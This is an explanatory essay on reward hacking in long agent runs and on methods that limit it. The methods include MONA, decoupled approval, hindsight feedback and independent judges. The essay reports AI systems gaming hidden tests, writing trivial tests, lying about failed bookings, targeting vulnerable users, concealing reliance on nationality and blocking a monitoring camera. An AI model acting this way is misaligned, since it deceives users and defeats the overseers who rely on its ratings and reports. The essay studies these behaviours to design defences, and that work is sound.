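Much of today's training relies on programs that run tests, and these programs have no preferences or beliefs to change. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), automatic checks on mathematical answers and code are now standard, whereas earlier models learned mostly from reward models fitted to human preferences. When a program alone decides the rating, a longer turn adds no incentive to change anyone's mind, but it can add opportunities to game the program. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used intermediate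 submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

Automatic checks also let developers train for much longer. With a learned reward model, a model trained for a long time tends to find shortcuts, such as favoured words or extra length, that raise the score without improving the answer. Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but longer training gives a model more chances to find their flaws.

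Developers may combine several kinds of reward, such as hidden tests for an agent's code and a person's rating of its report. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), every component added to shape a model's behaviour gives it something new to exploit. If one component is a person's judgment, the model again has an incentive to influence that person to increase that part of the reward.

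A reward model's parameters stay fixed while it scores, so its standards don't change between ratings, and an agent can't build up trust with it over a week of messages. It can still give persuasive text a higher score, and a longer run may contain more text for it to evaluate. It may also have learned the weaknesses of the people whose ratings trained it. If those people preferred confident reports, the reward model will probably score such reports higher too.

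### Whether training finds the strategy

An incentive does not guarantee that a model will learn the behaviour, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Longer turns make elaborate strategies possible, but the model may not find them by chance. Suppose a strategy needs several separate moves, and the model makes each by chance in 10% of runs. In 100,000 training runs, a three-move strategy would occur about 100 times, while a six-move strategy, which occurs in one run in a million, would probably never appear. Very long turns also allow fewer training runs, and Carlsmith doubts that developers have time to train a model on many year-long episodes.

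Short strategies are much easier to find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Although the model had already received safety training and the method relied on random sampling to discover new behaviour, harmful strategies emerged within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should make the trip.

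In another test, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. This resembles influence within a longer turn, because an early message can raise later ratings by changing the user's state of mind. But the conversations had only two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

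A model can learn a strategy that works on only some judges. In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to identify and target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of the total, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

Training can also build a long strategy from smaller parts. If each reassuring update raises the final rating slightly, training can reinforce each one separately, so no single run has to contain them all by chance. Training can't build a strategy this way if the early moves don't help, or lower the rating, unless the later ones follow. But a model that can reason about its judge might think of such a strategy and try it deliberately. Højmark and colleagues found that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour, but they did not test plans that span many messages.

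The learning method matters too. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, an outer learning loop brought back cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. A similar loop led their simulated content recommender to change its audience, revealing an incentive that already existed.

### When the extra length matters

A longer turn adds an incentive to influence the judge only if it allows influence that a shorter turn did not, or makes existing influence more rewarding. Flattery that fits into one sentence could already earn a higher rating in shorter turns. The added influence must affect the judge or the evidence before the rating, and its effect must last until then. It must also raise the rating by more than the same effort spent on the work would, after counting any harm that the judge notices in time. The model must also try the strategy often enough for training to reinforce it, or it won't become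 a learned behaviour.

A long run most easily adds an incentive to influence the judge when the agent writes repeatedly to the person who will rate it, the result is hard to check, and the work no longer needs all the time allowed. If the judge sees only the finished work, extra length matters to the extent that it gives the agent more control over the evidence. When a program checks a mathematical proof line by line, the agent has nobody to influence, however many hours the proof takes.

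## Cutting long runs into shorter rated steps

If an agent works for six hours, a judge could rate the work after each hour instead of giving all six hours a single rating, and training could credit each hour only with its own rating. An exaggeration in the first hour would then get no credit for the relief it produced in the sixth. However, the benefits of honest work often come late too. If an agent spends its first hour reading documentation, and the judge rates only what that hour achieved, training will teach it to skip the reading.

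Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to discourage the exaggeration without discouraging the reading. The training is myopic because no reward from a later step reaches an earlier one. The foresight comes from a judge that rates each step by how much it seems to help with the rest of the task.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted ratings

Ordinary training credits a step with its own reward and the rewards of every step after it. MONA credits it only with

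r + a

where r is the reward for what the step achieves immediately and a is the judge's *approval*, a rating of how useful the step looks for the future, given without seeing what it led to. In many tasks r is zero until the last step, so approval provides nearly all the guidance before then.

Approval can come from a person, a model trained to predict people's ratings, or a team that spends weeks researching the likely consequences. The agent can also explain why its step is a good idea before the judge rates it, though Farquhar and colleagues note that this can make reward hacking within the step more likely.

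The agent that moved 50 billing reports to a new database could write a script that compares the amounts in each one, or a quicker script that only counts rows. Suppose the judge rates the script when the agent writes it, and later rates the agent's final report. Comparing the amounts exposes errors, so it makes the final report less impressive.

| | Compare the amounts | Count the rows |
|---|---|---|
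| Judge's rating of the script | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Judge's rating of the final report | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Credit to the script if only the report's rating counts | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Credit to the script if training adds both ratings | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Credit to the script under MONA | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Rating the script separately does not help if training then adds its rating to the report's, because the clean report outweighs the slightly worse script. Only MONA favours the script that compares the amounts. The judge just has to find that script a little more useful than the one that counts rows, and doesn't have to realize that counting rows will hide errors.

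Researchers call rating individual steps "process supervision", but the term can obscure this difference. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, told Filan (2025) that some people once used the term for exactly what MONA does. It now usually means rewarding individual steps while still training on the sum of those rewards.

### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues use the test from *Agent Incentives* to identify exactly which incentives MONA removes. The test looks for paths of arrows from a decision to the reward in a causal diagram. Under ordinary training, the decision at step i has a path to reward through every later situation, because each situation affects both the next one and a reward.

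Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that a MONA agent choosing its action at step i has an incentive to control the immediate reward, the current approval and the situation that the action immediately produces. It has no incentive to control any situation or reward from step i + 1 to step T. The proof is that later rewards don't count toward the objective for step i, so no path leads through a later situation to anything that does count.

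The result holds only if approval does not depend on what happens next. If the judge waited to see step i + 1 before approving step i, a new arrow would lead from the later situation to the approval, and the incentive would return.

The theorem also does not remove the incentive to influence the present judge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent could still gain by making a human rater believe that its action will turn out well. In one version of the example of Elena's website, each reassuring update closed a tenth of the remaining gap between her confidence in the agent and complete confidence. Suppose the agent sends 12 updates, and she now rates the work after every second one. Each pair of updates closes 19% of the remaining gap before she rates the work, which raises her rating, so training still reinforces the updates. After six such steps, they have closed 72% of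 the original gap, the same as with one rating at the end.

Shorter steps therefore remove the reward for Monday's false warning, which annoyed Elena at first and didn't work until Friday. Reassurance that works at once is still rewarded, even though its effects build up from step to step.

The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the first step of a multi-step hack might happen to be the step that people like best. A model might also have acquired its own goals and use one step to commit itself to a course that serves them later. MONA training does not reward this, but it might still select a model that does it for other reasons.

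### A horizon of several steps

Developers can choose a setting between MONA and ordinary training by letting a fixed number of later rewards count. With a horizon of M steps, a step receives credit for

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(M−1)r_(M−1) + a

where a is now the judge's approval of the position reached when the M steps end. M = 1 is MONA itself, and setting M to the length of the whole task gives ordinary training. Under a discount rate alone, distant rewards fade gradually. Here nearby rewards can count in full, and those past the limit don't count at all.

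When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the limit can still influence a step indirectly. Suppose each day is a step and M = 2. Training credits Monday's step with the rewards for Monday and Tuesday, and Tuesday's step with the rewards for Tuesday and Wednesday. Wednesday's reward therefore helps shape the agent's behaviour on Tuesday, and Monday's step adapts to that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues find the effects of this indirect influence hard to predict but expect them to be milder than those of training on the full run.

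A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, but not always. In the paper's small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the path that looks best over two steps leads to a bad outcome on the third.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings they built to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. In each comparison, both methods received the same ratings and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted toward earlier ones.

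#### Code and self-written tests

In one setting, an agent running on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. This represents tasks in which developers have to rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The agent was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

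After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was writing trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote one that returned the list unchanged, and wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already sorted. Given the same task, the MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function. Across ten repetitions of the experiment, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

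Filan asked why MONA had discouraged the trivial tests, since they were correct and should have scored as well as thorough ones. Lindner thought the rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought the preference was realistic, because a person who saw the same test ten times would also find it odd. MONA's success here therefore seems to depend on the rater having a vague preference for ordinary work. If the rater had scored both kinds of test equally, training would have favored neither at that step, and the agent would probably have kept its initial habits.

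#### Loan decisions

In the loan experiment, the same model summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers generated the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a separate model penalized any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

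Ordinary training exceeded that limit, and MONA came close to it. Both agents almost entirely avoided the penalty for mentioning nationality. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same correct answer. The MONA agent's reward hardly changed, but the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, which showed that its decisions still depended on nationality.

The penalty did not cause the ordinary agent to conceal this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

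To test whether the hack needed both steps, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any such model would read its summaries. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which means its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other.

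The MONA result may depend partly on limited training. Filan pointed out that a summary could accidentally contain hints of nationality, and MONA would still reward the agent for using them in the second step. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training. He expected such accidents to be much less likely when a hack requires passing on more than one fact.

#### Blocking a camera

The remaining experiment used a simple grid world, which allowed longer runs. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes into a hole. It receives 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn nearly twice the reward. The researchers wanted it to push in one box and stop, and they calculated its approval from a policy that did that.

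The agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one.

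The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the researchers' released data, ordinary training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5% of runs and behaving as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent hacked in 0% of runs and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also trained an agent that always blocked the camera to stop, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

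Another experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the hack that MONA was meant to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always returned to competitive bidding.

### When the judge looks at simulated outcomes

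A judge who finds a half-finished task hard to rate might simulate the rest of it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which did not learn during the experiment, read each summary and made a decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The training was still myopic, with a horizon of one step, and the agent could not coordinate with its own later behaviour because the frozen copy made the decision. But the method of producing the approval brought the hack back. The agent learned to write summaries that led the copy to decide by nationality, and when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed again.

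The paper ranks six ways of producing approval, from the safest to one equivalent to ordinary training. The main experiments with language models used the second method in the table, and the simulation with the frozen copy is an example of the fourth.

| How the judge forms an approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after the agent's step | Only steps that would help the judge |
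| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose usefulness the judge can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the judge doesn't notice |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator and scores the result | Also steps that nudge the judge into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
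| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

Methods lower in the table give the agent more useful information about what works, so a developer might choose them. In the loan task, for instance, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary gave away the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward, and the judge would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Showing the judge a simulated outcome before it gives a rating, as Liang and colleagues did when they trained their shopping assistant, makes the judge better informed but carries the same risk.

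### The dispute over forecasts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to far-sighted ratings in 2020, years before MONA, as part of a set of arguments against myopic training. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, disputed his arguments in the comments. Both accepted that a myopically trained model might still think far ahead, but they disagreed about whether the training removes the reward for manipulating the judge.

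Shah agreed that if manipulation takes N actions, the judge should rate the agent before it has taken all N. Ngo answered that stopping earlier is not enough. To rate an early action, the judge has to predict where it will lead and decide how good that outcome would be. If the finished result would wrongly impress the judge, an accurate prediction of it may do the same, and the judge will then approve the first action of the plan.

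Filan raised a version of this with Lindner, using Ngo's example of an AI writing a book. The judge reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because he expects it to sell well, without realizing that it will be pro-AI propaganda. Lindner accepted that the best policy under MONA could in principle carry out such a plan. He thought training was unlikely to find that policy, because each step would have to look better to the judge than ordinary work.

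In their conversation, Filan worked out that the vulnerable judge is one who foresees the payoff but not how the agent will get it. A judge who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to approve the setup, and one who foresees both will disapprove. Elena would approve of Monday's false warning only if she predicted that she would be delighted on Friday but failed to see that the warning would be the reason. Lindner thought this combination was uncommon in people but could easily arise with a prediction market. Filan suggested a harder case, in which the agent sets up a company or a program to pursue some goal, and the judge can tell that it will probably succeed but not how.

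Ngo and Shah also discussed a judge who waits for the whole run to finish and then approves or disapproves each action. Shah suggested this as a way to give the judge more information while keeping a separate rating for each action. Ngo pointed out that if actions 1 to N have misled the judge about the result, the judge will approve all of them. The judge would then be assigning credit much as ordinary training does, and the manipulation would earn the same reward. Ngo called this arrangement semi-myopic and thought it would reduce the loss in performance but leave the judge more open to manipulation. MONA rules it out by requiring that approval not depend on observed consequences.

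Shah mainly argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in an automatic reward. He gave the example of an AI that played a boat-racing game by driving in circles to collect points, which a person rating each action would not have approved of. Ngo replied that the danger returns if the judge approves whatever seems likely to produce more points, which is roughly what a judge has to do to train a capable agent.

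Another researcher, Alex Turner, thought a dangerous plan would still be unlikely because it would need many independent approvals. Ngo did not think the approvals would be independent, since the judge would evaluate every action by the same question and could make the same mistake each time.

By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can approve an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, particularly if AI assistance made the judge more capable than the agent. The later experiments give each side some support. Nationality drove the loan decisions again when approval came from an accurate forecast of the reward, as Ngo's argument would predict. The hack did not appear when the judge rated only how good the current step looked, as Shah had proposed.

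### How long a step should be

Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be short enough for the judge to evaluate accurately, and safely shorter than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Many environments have a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server, but it can be too long. These limits might allow long steps for a weak agent, but the safe length could be very short for an agent far more capable than people, and developers might not know how short. The camera experiment has the same difficulty, since the safe horizon depended on how many boxes it took to block the camera, and in practice developers won't know how many moves a hack needs.

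Lindner would choose the longest step those limits allow, because a longer step gives the agent room to find better strategies. He would consider a step too long if the model could use it to do catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people could not recover. For example, a developer might let an agent work for an hour and then rate whether it has a good approach to the problem, instead of rating the result after a day. He would set the length by analysing what the model could do in a given time and testing how well the judge evaluates steps of different lengths. AI assistance for the judge could make longer steps safe.

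Steps may need to be shorter to keep an agent from influencing its judge than to keep it from doing lasting damage. Filan observed that an agent may need very little time to corrupt a judgment through something like sycophancy. An hour might be too short to do irrecoverable harm but leave plenty of time to flatter someone or write a weak test.

In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues about MONA, Shah suggested that for an agent that uses a computer, perhaps 100 small actions, such as clicks, could be grouped into one step. He would also let the judge see the immediate result of the step, which he thought was mostly safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive judge approves a click on the menu instead of the booking page. The judge can see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. Shah thought the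 agent might be somewhat inefficient but could still complete the booking.

### What can still go wrong inside a step

The programming experiment also produced a hack that needs only one step. The agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Such a program would pass even thorough, correct tests. Lindner said this happened more often under ordinary training, but MONA does nothing to prevent it. The penalty for long programs limited it, because a program with a special case for every test takes more code.

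Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can detect and fix such a hack more easily. The example partly supports this, since the whole trick is visible in one short program and a simple rule removed the incentive to use it. But the argument depends on each step being small. A step that covers an hour of work could contain thousands of lines of code, and the judge would have to notice a trick somewhere in them.

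Both experiments with language models had only two steps, and the agent had no private scratchpad for planning. Since a long chain of thought without tools counts as part of one step, the experiments don't show how MONA would affect a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens about what its judge will rate highly before it acts.

One proposal in the discussion of MONA would cut the chain of thought into steps. A person would see a problem, the reasoning so far and two possible continuations, and choose the better one, favouring steps that are easy to follow even over a correct leap that nobody could understand. In a long chain, AI debaters would point out problems the person might miss, such as a sentence that only repeats something from 50,000 tokens earlier. The developers would then train a model to imitate these choices and use it to provide the approval. As Lindner had warned about rating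 the chain of thought, the model being trained might learn to make its reasoning look good while keeping the same hidden content. Under MONA, an early step would at least get no credit for helping the final answer.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained on approval can learn only what its judge can recognize as useful. In an example from Ngo, an agent sends an email and the judge can't tell whether it was a good idea. In ordinary training the judge can wait to reward the agent until the reply shows whether the email worked, but in myopic training the judge has to decide immediately.

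This doesn't limit the agent to what the judge could do alone. Suppose the approval for each step equals the total reward an expert would earn from the resulting position. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent would then earn at least as much as the expert from any starting point. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward, then does the same at the next step. If the approval were based on the best possible play instead of the expert's, MONA would find the best possible policy.

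Real judges fall between these cases. The paper's example of what MONA would probably miss is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, so a human judge would probably not have approved it beforehand. Filan, who follows computer Go, considered it a poor example because the commentators and Lee took the move seriously once they saw it. He thought some opening moves that AI programs later introduced were better examples, since people often understood them only after looking about ten moves ahead.

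He suggested training a Go program using a good amateur player's evaluations as the approval signal, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected that this method could produce play well above human level, because people can recognize good ideas they would not have had themselves. He compared it to reading a student's research proposal and seeing at once that someone should carry it out.

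In the code and loan experiments, MONA lowered the measured reward and improved the behaviour that the researchers wanted. They had designed both tasks so that the measured reward was misleading, so these results are not good evidence of how much MONA reduces performance in general. When a program can check the result reliably, MONA would lower the reward with little benefit.

More frequent ratings also cost money. Cutting an eight-hour run into one-hour steps requires eight judgments instead of one, and the judge has to think ahead for each. Lindner expected the cost of approval to outweigh any savings in computation. He noted that MONA might learn from fewer examples in some tasks, because it reinforces good early steps directly and the agent then continues from better positions.

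When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to find them.

Reward hacking has become a bigger problem since then. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. However, METR's estimates are based on cheating that it detected, and the case for MONA is strongest when the judge can't detect the cheating.

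### Imperfect judges and realistic agents

In the camera experiment, MONA used approval calculated from a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced this with approval from two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One predicted whether the agent would end up behaving as intended, the other predicted whether it would end up hacking, and the approval was the difference between their predictions.

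The best version never blocked the camera, but it mostly failed to do anything useful. It did what the researchers wanted in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% for the original approval. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may not mean the method worked. The training runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 moves compared with about a million in the original. Most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn the task or start blocking the camera.

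These experiments do not show how MONA would perform with the agents that developers want to build. The team first tried more realistic settings, but the language models of the time were too weak for multi-step training to work, with or without MONA. Lindner told Filan that realistic demonstrations were the follow-up he most wanted, and suggested building the best possible agent for a real task and then working out how to provide approval for its actions. In the discussion of the team's post, one of the researchers wrote that such experiments had probably become easier, but that the core team had moved on to other work.

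## Keeping the judge independent when the turn stays long

Shorter steps need more ratings and can reduce performance, so many developers will keep long rated turns. If a six-hour run gets a single rating, every step is still credited based on that rating. But the developer can choose who gives the rating, what they examine and when, which can leave the agent fewer ways to influence it.

### A judge outside the run

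Elena gave her new website 0.9 because the agent had falsely warned her that it might be late, and she was relieved on Friday when it wasn't. A reviewer who never saw the warning would give the same website 0.7 whether or not the agent had given the warning, so training would not reward the exaggeration.

This works only if the agent can't influence the reviewer in any other way. If the reviewer reads the conversation, Elena's thanks could raise the rating. The reviewer also has to know what Elena wanted, but shouldn't learn it from the agent. Elena could write down her criteria before the run begins.

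Many users already leave an agent alone until it finishes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners oversee agents, 52.3% of survey respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calls this the dominant practice in current agent systems. It gives the agent little chance to persuade the user during the run, but a user who judges only the finished work depends on what the agent delivers and can still be misled by it.

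### Checking the work itself

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much a judge misses by reading only the final reply. It used a simulated support desk in which a program can determine exactly whether each run is correct, and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault.

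The model had no way to detect the faults, although that result looks like partial success. Each faulty run was made from a correct one, and the model was given the same text for both, so it flagged them equally often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

In the invented billing job, a judge who opened the agent's script could see that it only counted rows. But real cases would be harder to judge than Mohammadi's, because an agent can spread a misleading choice over hundreds of tool calls.

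Checking the result directly can be more reliable than reading a record of the run. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automated judges on 120 runs in which agents used desktop software. A model that read the agent's reasoning and actions, then looked at selected screenshots, matched human verdicts on 95 runs. A program that read the application's state matched them on 113. Important mistakes were often tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

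Developers can write such a program only if they can define success in advance. For less clearly defined tasks, a model can collect evidence before giving a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that open files, probe the environment or hand part of the check to another model, and use what they find in later checks. The automated manager in *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for supervising long runs, breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence on each in the transcript and the agent's files.

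How independent these judges are depends on where their evidence comes from. A judge that reads the agent's test results relies on tests the agent may have chosen. If the judge instead used its own script to check the amounts in all 50 billing reports, it would find any wrong amount. Hiding an error would then earn the agent 0, compared with 0.5 for admitting it.

Judges can also look for decisions the agent never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices the user wasn't told about, such as assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete. The choice to count rows would be one example. The monitor must also point to evidence the user can check.

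However, a judge that reads a whole transcript also reads everything the agent wrote, so training can reward text that impresses the judge. Lindner raised the same concern about rating the chain of thought. A judge that looks mainly at files and application states is less exposed to this risk.

### Step-level rewards that still add up

A judge that inspects every step can also score every step. Developers want this because a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal about each step as runs get longer, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents. Scoring each step does not make training myopic, though. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports that most methods that train on individual steps credit each one with the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones, so an early step still gets credit for every later score it raises.

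Additional scores can even create an incentive to influence the judge. Suppose Elena rates Monday's message and then Friday's delivery. The false warning lowers Monday's rating by 0.4 and her relief raises Friday's by 0.2, so the agent loses 0.2 in total. If the agent instead delivers the website in three parts on Friday, and her relief raises the rating of each part by 0.2, the agent gains 0.2 in total from the warning. Under myopic training, the agent would lose 0.4 in both cases.

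Some methods tie the step scores even more closely to the final result. *HIPIF* (2026) scores each step by combining penalties for faulty steps with the final outcome. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much it draws on earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered to the final response. It then rewards or penalizes those steps according to how the end of the run compares with a running average. Because the clean report relied on the output of the script that counted rows, that script could receive a large share of the credit.

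Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores can itself cause reward hacking. They trained models on mathematics problems, with a second model scoring each step of the reasoning. Steps in which the trained model thought about the problem tended to score well, and when the scores were added up, it learned to produce those steps without solving anything. They then replaced the sum with the lowest score from the current step onward. This made training stable, and it reached performance comparable to training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

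Even so, the lowest score can come from a later step. In the billing example, the judge gave the careful script 0.7 and its less impressive final report 0.6, so the script would get 0.6. The judge gave the row-counting script 0.6 and its report 0.9, so that script would also get 0.6. If the judge had given the row-counting script 0.65, it would have received more credit than the careful script, even though the judge would still have rated the careful script higher.

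In *Counsel* (2026), a model evaluates each step using only the information the agent had at that point. This meets the MONA condition that approval must not depend on what happens next. But if training adds up these ratings, early steps still get credit for later ones, as they did under ordinary training in the MONA experiments.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an agent whose actions can distort the feedback on those same actions. Their remedy is to ask the judge about a different action from the one the agent carries out. Each round has four parts:

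1. The agent picks an action at random according to its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently picks another action from the same policy, for the same situation, and asks the judge about that one.
3. The judge rates the queried action by its likely long-term value. If the executed action has tampered with the feedback, the agent receives a distorted rating.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the queried action using only this rating, with no credit from later steps.

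Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the judge, which deserves 0. Flattery raises the judge's next rating by 5, whichever action is being rated. If the judge rates the executed action, work gets 1 and flattery gets 5. The table shows what happens under decoupled approval when the agent chooses each action half the time.

| Action the judge rates | Rating after the agent worked | Rating after the agent flattered | Average |
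|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Flattery | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Work again scores 1 point more than flattery, as it should. The agent still flatters the judge sometimes, but the extra 5 points are as likely to go to work as to flattery.

The general argument uses the policy-gradient formula. Let k be the queried action, p(k) its probability, d(k) the rating it deserves and c the distortion caused by the executed action. The average update is

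E[(d(k) + c) × ∇ log p(k)] = E[d(k) × ∇ log p(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log p(k)]

The agent chooses the two actions independently, so the last term splits into two factors. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. On average, training therefore changes the agent exactly as it would with an undistorted judge.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the judge is asked about. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real situations. An action might raise only the ratings of similar actions, for instance if flattery convinces the judge that flattery is useful. If flattery adds 5 only to ratings of flattery, it averages 2.5 in the example, while work averages 1. But if the agent flatters only one time in ten, flattery averages 0.5, still below the average for work. The researchers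 suspect that decoupling can often prevent tampering as long as such actions are rare.

The experiment tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. The table shows the results for the main task, using the policy-gradient versions of the two approval methods.

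| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic training on approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic training on approval accounted for most of the improvement. The agent trained this way still moved the blocks when it came across them, but it didn't go looking for them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was probably more accurate than a person's would be.

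The method is hard to apply to a whole six-hour run, because the judge would have to rate a run that never happened without knowing what the tools would have returned. It works better for individual decisions. For example, while the agent sends Elena an ordinary progress update, a judge could rate the false warning the agent might have sent instead. This doesn't interrupt the run, but the developer has to replace the single final rating with ratings of separate decisions. Decoupling also offers no protection if the description of the proposed action is misleading.

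### Feedback after the consequences

A judge who rates a run as soon as it ends has to guess how useful the work will be, and the agent can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues show the judge a simulated outcome first, so the judge doesn't have to guess.

In their shopping task, only the assistant could see the features of the three products, and a simulated customer compared its service with another assistant's. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

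When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. In one case, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Hindsight training also made people's immediate ratings more informative. When people shopped with the two assistants, their immediate ratings correlated significantly with how much they actually benefited only for the assistant trained with hindsight.

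The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the assistant said. The simulator can get the product's features wrong, but the assistant can't change those features by praising the product, so it has no incentive to exploit the simulator's errors.

An agent that does more than talk could break this independence. An agent that builds a website can also install the visitor counter that Elena will later use to judge it, whereas a shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution. If Elena waits a month before rating the site, her relief on Friday will probably have faded, but the agent could still gain by making the counter overcount visitors.

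Farquhar and colleagues also object to hindsight feedback, because approval based on outcomes can reward hacks that take several steps. They regard such feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, which needs only one step. In their loan experiment, simulated outcomes led the model to base decisions on nationality again, even though training was myopic. For future systems far more capable than people, they consider it safer to rate steps by foresight and address sycophancy separately, with methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. Lindner also warned Filan that people who no longer understand a situation may trust a numerical reward more than their own judgment.

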